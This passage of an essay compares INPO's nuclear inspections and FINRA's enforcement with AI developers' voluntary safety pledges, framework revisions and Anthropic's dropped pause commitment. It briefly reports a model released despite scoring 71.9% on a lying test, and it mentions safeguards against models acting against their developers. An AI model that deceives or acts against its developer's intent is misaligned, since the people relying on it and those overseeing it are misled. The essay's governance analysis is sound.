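The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) are the strongest examples of an industry policing itself. An American nuclear operator that left INPO would probably lose its insurance, and a stockbroker that left FINRA would have to stop trading. Google, by contrast, could drop its fact-checking commitments in Europe and keep operating there. American nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began inspecting them, though nobody has measured how much of the improvement was due to INPO. FINRA bars or suspends hundreds of people every year, yet many brokers with records of misconduct keep working.

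### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended stricter federal rules, but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO that December. They already had a statutory regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but one of INPO's founders later told the NRC that the utilities had "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to an NRC transcript.

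*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which considers whether oil companies could copy INPO's methods, gives the fullest public account of them. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and review their findings for another week or two. They watch crews handle emergencies in a simulator and examine how managers correct mistakes. INPO avoids checklists so that plants do not settle for ticking boxes, the main weakness of the chemical industry's audits.

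Around 2010, INPO had about 400 employees for 66 sites. The utilities funded it in proportion to the number of reactors they owned, so it could match the industry's salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

### Why chief executives listen

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. According to the commission, about 40% of sites received a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 means problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

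Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the sites that received a 1.

The grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers the plants, sends staff to INPO's office to read the grades and charges the best sites less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a company without it could not easily keep running its plants. No company has tested this by leaving; the NRC reported that every organisation with legal authority to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant had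 been a member continuously since INPO began.

Reactor owners also share liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe over $600 million for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led the industry to create INPO.

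In 1979, the utilities' fear of the public and the NRC was probably a stronger reason than money. Another accident might have closed plants across the country, whereas the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger. Rees found that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

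### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and called the problems longstanding. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO scheduled more inspections, met company officials and sent letters, but was still dissatisfied with the company's response.

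In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric needed the agency's permission to restart and submitted a recovery plan. INPO convened an industry panel to review the plan, and the panel condemned it as seriously flawed. INPO put much of the blame on the company's senior management, and in early 1988 its criticism reached the board. Several top executives lost their jobs. The plant did not restart until 1989.

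The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown and treated the case as the moment the industry learned how much power INPO had. But INPO knew what was wrong with the plant's management and had criticised it privately for more than two years without getting the problems fixed. The criticism became much harder to ignore once the plant was closed, because the company was losing money every day and only the NRC could keep the reactors off or let them restart.

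The executives' departure probably made INPO's later warnings more effective, because chief executives now knew they could lose their own careers. This raised S in the earlier condition for keeping a pledge.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, since a company can raise it for a while by putting off repairs. More direct measures also improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the commission reported that the collective rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level.

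INPO's contribution is hard to isolate. Every nuclear operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way they could for Responsible Care. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning in the same years. From the late 1990s, many owners also began selling power in competitive markets, where they earned more by keeping their reactors running.

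Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that it had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full output. Any such model has to assume how the plants would have performed without INPO. Rees also credited self-regulation with much of the change, but a history of one industry cannot establish what would have happened without it either.

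Plant owners had good commercial reasons to follow INPO's advice. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. That is about ten times what INPO cost per reactor in 2010, although carrying out its recommendations costs more than the membership fee.

### What the public cannot see

INPO shows its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. When it shares a lesson with other plants, it removes the name of the site. It meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants, but people who live near a plant never learn its grade.

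The main argument for secrecy is that staff will admit mistakes more readily if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had sought INPO reports held by the NRC, and the court let the agency withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. If the court had ordered their release, INPO might have stopped sharing them even with the NRC.

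The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders have no good way to check. If 80% to 90% of sites receive one of the top two grades, the plants may be excellent or the graders lenient.

INPO's inspections have missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The cavity had been growing for years without INPO or the NRC noticing. The workers found it while doing checks for cracks that the NRC had requested at plants of that type.

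### Companies that never saw Three Mile Island

Most companies now developing new kinds of reactor have never built one. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. The concern is reasonable, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

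The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but intrusive inspections did not fix Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. If companies think the NRC is unlikely to act, they may take INPO less seriously too.

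### FINRA's powers over brokers

INPO membership is legally voluntary, though leaving would be hard, whereas FINRA membership is compulsory. FINRA grew out of the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges form an association to regulate themselves under the SEC. They set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. Dealers could choose not to join until 1983, when Congress made membership mandatory, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's work of regulating member firms.

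FINRA writes rules for its members, and once the SEC approves them they have the force of law. When FINRA suspects a violation, its staff investigate and bring charges before FINRA's own hearing officers. A firm or broker that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can overturn punishments imposed by FINRA and other self-regulatory organisations. In August 2026 it cancelled a fine that the country's largest clearing agency had imposed on a broker, but upheld the agency's decision to stop serving the firm, according to Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban*.

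A brokerage that resigns from FINRA to avoid a rule has to leave the business, which Lorillard did not have to do when it left the cigarette code.

### When the dealers controlled their own regulator

Compulsory rules do little if the firms they restrain control the enforcer. In the early 1990s the NASD also owned Nasdaq, an electronic stock market where dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell shares. Dealers could quote in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they avoided odd eighths, such as $20⅛. That kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been as little as 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes therefore lost at least $250, when the loss could have been as little as $125.

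Two economists drew public attention to the pattern in 1994. In its 1996 report, the SEC found that the NASD knew of facts pointing to the practice by 1990 but failed to investigate properly. The report also found the NASD lax in enforcing rules that required dealers to honour their quoted prices and report trades on time. The SEC blamed the dealers' undue influence over the association, including its disciplinary process. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings. It committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement, and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

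FINRA now wants to reverse that last reform. Under a proposal it filed in November 2026, industry members would outnumber public members on the board by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that it needs the industry's expertise, that the old conflict of interest ended when the NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff, rather than board members, decide whom to charge. These are fair points, but the dealers' influence in the 1990s extended well beyond running the market, and the board would still oversee the budget and regulatory policy. The SEC has to approve the change.

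### Fines, bars and repeat misconduct

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these figures for its enforcement work:

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | Restitution ($ million) | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 | 328 |
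| 2023 | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 | 354 |

Disgorgement means giving up the profits of a violation, and restitution means repaying customers. FINRA rarely ends a broker's career by barring them. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports 634,498 registered brokers in 2024, so FINRA barred about one in 3,500.

Enforcement appears to have weakened in 2025. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions, down from 552 the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but without a $26 million penalty against the trading company Robinhood they would have fallen by 15%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Fewer cases could also mean that brokers behaved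 better.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best evidence on brokers' behaviour. It uses public records that FINRA maintains to follow every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulator's sanction or a settlement with a customer, and about a third of those had more than one. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs afterwards, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

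Some firms settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them, so not every record reflects real wrongdoing, but this is unlikely to explain why past offenders were so much more likely to offend again. FINRA can permanently bar a broker, but for most offences it imposes much lighter penalties, and other firms are willing to hire the offenders. The researchers could track these brokers only because FINRA publishes individual disciplinary records, and no outsider could do a similar study with INPO's grades.

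### The case that FINRA is unconstitutional

FINRA's compulsory powers have also exposed it to legal challenges. Opponents argue that if it is a private company, Congress cannot let it punish people without close government supervision. They argue that if it is part of the government, the government must appoint its hearing officers, and the people it charges may have a right to a jury.

The first argument has had some success. FINRA tried to use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA had to give the SEC a chance to review the expulsion first. The ruling was narrow, but FINRA has since proposed to make such reviews a general rule. In April 2026 a lower court dismissed the rest of Alpine's case, holding that FINRA is a private entity and that the court had no jurisdiction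 over the claim to a jury trial, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

The argument for a right to a jury may be a greater threat to FINRA. Eric Smith owned most of a company that controlled a brokerage but had never registered with FINRA himself. FINRA banned him from the industry for life and ordered him to repay more than $130,000. In 2026 another appeals court upheld the decision because Smith had raised his constitutional objections too late, but the majority said he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury.

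One of the judges, Eric Murphy, went further, writing that brokers who chose to join a private exchange in the nineteenth century could reasonably be said to have accepted its private justice. Since 1983, however, brokers have had to join, and the government may not be allowed to make people give up a constitutional right in order to work. If the courts adopt this view, compulsory membership, which makes FINRA effective, could also prevent it from punishing people in its own hearings. A legislature that gave another industry a similar body would face the same risk.

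### Why INPO is hard to copy

In the title of a 2015 talk, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, asked why self-regulation works in nuclear power and why other industries cannot replicate it (Ellis, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). The oil spill commission had given part of the answer in 2011. INPO dealt with 26 utilities running a few known designs at fixed sites. Offshore oil companies were more varied and worked in different places, using changing technology that they did not want rivals' engineers to see.

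INPO relies on peer pressure, so its small membership matters. Twenty-six chief executives can meet in one room and remember who received a rating of 4. FINRA had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, so it uses formal charges and fines instead, which require legal powers. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI, which also has few leading firms. Some other proposals for AI favour a body more like FINRA.

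Members also need to agree on what good performance is. Nuclear operators can compare emergency shutdowns, radiation exposure and the reliability of safety systems, so a chief executive with a bad grade cannot easily dismiss it as a matter of opinion. These measures work best for frequent, minor failures and are a less reliable guide to rare disasters, as the near miss at the Davis-Besse plant suggested.

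The commission advised oil companies to set up a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. It pointed out that the government could make membership a condition of drilling in federal waters. In 2011 the industry instead created the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

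A disaster at a coal plant suggests that these conditions matter more than the character of the companies involved. Electric utilities had resisted regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal, and offered a voluntary "Action Plan" for managing it. The EPA held back from regulating it. In December 2008 an earthen dam owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority gave way in eastern Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The Authority, a government-owned utility, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. Other utilities had strong reasons to worry about the safety of those reactors, but they did not have to help pay for the ash cleanup.

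## AI developers' pledges from 2023 to 2026

AI developers have no industry body that can punish them as INPO and FINRA can punish their members. Leading developers made two sets of promises to governments, in 2023 and 2024, before six of them signed the White House accord of September 2026. Neither set carried a penalty. On average, the companies could show that they had kept about half of the first set. Most of them kept the central promise of the second set by publishing rules for handling dangerous models. Several then weakened the most expensive rule, which was to stop work on a model they could not make safe. California and the European Union now make parts of these rules legally binding, though the developers still write most of the rules themselves.

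### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments did not replace any existing law. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

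The companies promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
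6. report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

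An outsider could easily check whether a company offered rewards for reporting weaknesses, but a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" was much harder to check. The White House set up no system for monitoring the companies and did not require them to report their progress.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only material the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

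The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed about five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence that it had acted, even if it had acted in private. The study therefore measures publicly documented compliance, which may be lower than actual compliance. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything.

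This matters most for model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.) A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. But for each of the three security points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some signatories build few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

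Other scores were too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. This fits Lenox's suggestion that large, visible companies do most to keep a collective pledge, although large companies also publish more documents. The study could not measure how much the companies would have done without the pledge. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies do that anyway to attract customers.

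### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would explain how the company would test its most capable models and what it would do if they proved dangerous. It would also identify levels of risk that the company considered intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risk below those levels, it would not develop or release the model.

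Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Most frameworks consist of "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must protect the model's weights against theft and add filters that block dangerous answers before release.

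*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had kept the promise to publish a framework and six, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu AI, had not. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

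These scores measure the strength of the promises, not whether companies kept them. The researchers chose a high standard and acknowledged that some of the methods it calls for may not exist yet. But a company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes a breach almost impossible to prove.

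The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed conduct as well as promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for strong action against extreme risks from AI, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the method penalised companies that release their model weights. The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding how safe any of them is.

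| Company | White House commitments demonstrated (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

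### Disputed breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether developers follow their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which the group thinks developers did not.

The clearest case involved xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing software. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks on a computer than when it only chats.

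In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

The third case concerned whether Google had tested the right model. That same month Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". The company first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new version, then said that it had run additional tests, but it did not publish the additional tests at the time.

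The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and the OpenAI and Google cases depend on how the companies' frameworks are interpreted. No outside body could settle either dispute before release. xAI's framework set a numerical limit, so anyone could compare the model's score with it, but xAI still decided which models the limit covered.

### Changes that developers did not announce

A company can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. It counted a change as material if the change altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the action, or how firm the obligation was.

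Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, told readers about each material change. If the account identified the change and its direction, Zhu counted it as announced. If it mentioned the commitment or the general type of commitment but not how it had changed, the change was partly announced. If it mentioned neither, the change was silent. The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form:

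strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's second framework, for example, had 42 material changes from its first. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of changes left unannounced is 57% (24 of 42) at the strict rate, which includes the partly announced changes, and 24% (10 of 42) at the lenient rate, which excludes them.

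Across the eight revisions for which developers published such an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI published no account of its four revisions. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but the announcement did not reveal that it had removed a number from one of them. The earlier version of that threshold was a model that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024.

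Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. When 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings and removals make up just under half of all material changes. Developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The figures have several limits:

- Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models came from Anthropic, whose own frameworks were in the sample.
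- Coders often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. When two other models coded a sample of 50 items, their agreement with Zhu on this question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.
- The rate depends on how finely one divides a framework. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.
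- The 64% leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

An outsider who relies on developers' summaries will miss many of the changes that matter. Leaving a change out of a summary is not necessarily an attempt to hide it, since the people who write the summary may concentrate on what is new.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic openly announced the most important change. In its original policy, it pledged not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became more dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026.

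Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but this did not prove they would help someone make a weapon. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to a report by the research organisation RAND, nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

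Competition was behind all of this. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. C, in the earlier condition for keeping a pledge, rises with every competitor that continues, as it did for the paint maker when its rival returned to the cheap solvent.

The old policy may also have distorted Anthropic's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, said the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had given in.

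The company kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It moved its more demanding security goals into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. It would grade its own progress on these goals but did not treat them as "hard commitments". Outside experts must review the risk reports only in limited circumstances.

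According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic could answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Since October 2024, the policy had also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding.

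Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out arguments against and for the change. A pause would have sent governments a much stronger warning than a report saying that risks are too high, and breaking the promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. Other developers had copied the company's policy and might now copy its retreat. If competition was the real problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. But Williams and Freund had never thought the company likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They ended up more positive about the change than they had been at first.

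I would be easy to overlook how little the change cost to make.

An AI developer can revise its own framework without withdrawing from it, whereas Lorillard had to resign from the cigarette code before it could advertise tar figures. Anthropic explained this revision at unusual length, but Zhu found that the explanation did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

### Clauses about competitors

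Other developers had made their promises depend on their rivals too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found such provisions, explicit or implied, at six companies in October 2025:

- Anthropic's was the clause from October 2024.
- OpenAI added one in April 2025. It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that developer.
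- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September but could still relax security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones.
- Meta's strictest threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.
- Microsoft and Amazon compared their models' dangers with those of tools already available, which could include competitors' models.

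The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a rival's model instead. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, but a developer can rarely measure a rival's safeguards accurately, and some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If six developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each accepts 3% more risk than the one before, the sixth developer's models will be about 19% riskier than the original standard allowed.

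By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

### A voluntary delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

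In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called his essay a step in the right direction but thought his proposals did not go far enough. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argued that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, probably with China's agreement.

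Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect would be limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly less capable. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

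Anthropic's delay is some evidence that a developer will make a real sacrifice without a law or a binding promise. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop for as long as a serious danger required, because Anthropic chose the delay's length and could end it at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

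### How parts of the frameworks became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework.

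The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria, review it at least once a year, and send the office any update within five business days, explaining what changed and why. The code therefore sets more of the framework's content than SB 53 does.

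Neither set of rules requires a developer to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu found a strict silent revision rate of 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but the rate did not fall.

The evidence on enforcement is limited. Gallagher, writing in 2026, described no penalty for any of the three disputed releases. SB 53 could not have applied to xAI's release, which came before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation, and OpenAI's dispute over its own wording shows how hard a violation might be to prove. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small. It was less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026.

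Developers can also limit which of their commitments become legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher called this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop the policy's pause commitment two months later without changing its legal obligations. Similarly, large platforms dropped commitments on disinformation in January 2025, before the EU gave its disinformation code legal weight.

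The state laws may not last either. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed that advice, American developers would still have legal duties in Europe, but their frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States.

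## What separated kept pledges from broken ones

Twenty car makers kept their promise to fit automatic brakes, and all eight companies in the PFOA programme reported meeting its targets. These are the clearest successes among the pledges that companies could legally have ignored. In most other cases, companies broke or abandoned the promise, or kept it while the harm continued. The table applies the five questions from the first section to each case. Its last three columns split the fifth question, what happened, into compliance, additionality and harm.

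| Pledge or scheme | Law avoided or set aside | How precise | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Compliance | Additionality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette code, 1964 | Warnings in advertisements | Detailed rules | Administrator the industry chose | Up to $100,000, but firms could resign | Good at first, then regular breaches | Small changes to advertisements | No clear fall |
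| US food advertising to children, 2006 | Possible federal limits | Detailed, but firms wrote the definitions | Business-funded body | Expulsion or referral to the FTC | Nearly complete | Some recipe changes | Most advertised food still unhealthy in 2013 |
| Responsible Care, US, 1989 | None | Procedures without amounts | Members, then auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, never used | Hard to judge | None found for emissions | Possibly fewer accidents at first |
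| PFOA phase-out, 2006 | None | 95% cut by each firm by 2010 | Firms, reporting to the EPA | Bad publicity, lawsuits | All eight report success | Partial | Blood levels fell, but substitutes carry risks |
| SEC supervision of investment banks, 2004 | Standard capital rule | Numerical standards | SEC staff | Unclear | Bear Stearns met its standards | Unknown | Two of the five banks collapsed |
| European car emissions, 1998 | A CO2 law | 140 grams by 2008 for the whole industry | European Commission | Threat of a law | Missed by 12 grams | Unknown | Emissions fell, but less on the road than in tests |
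| US automatic braking, 2016 | A braking rule | 95% of each firm's cars | IIHS and NHTSA, using firms' figures | Bad publicity | All 20 firms | Some, mainly among late finishers | Fewer crashes, but the pledge's share is unknown |
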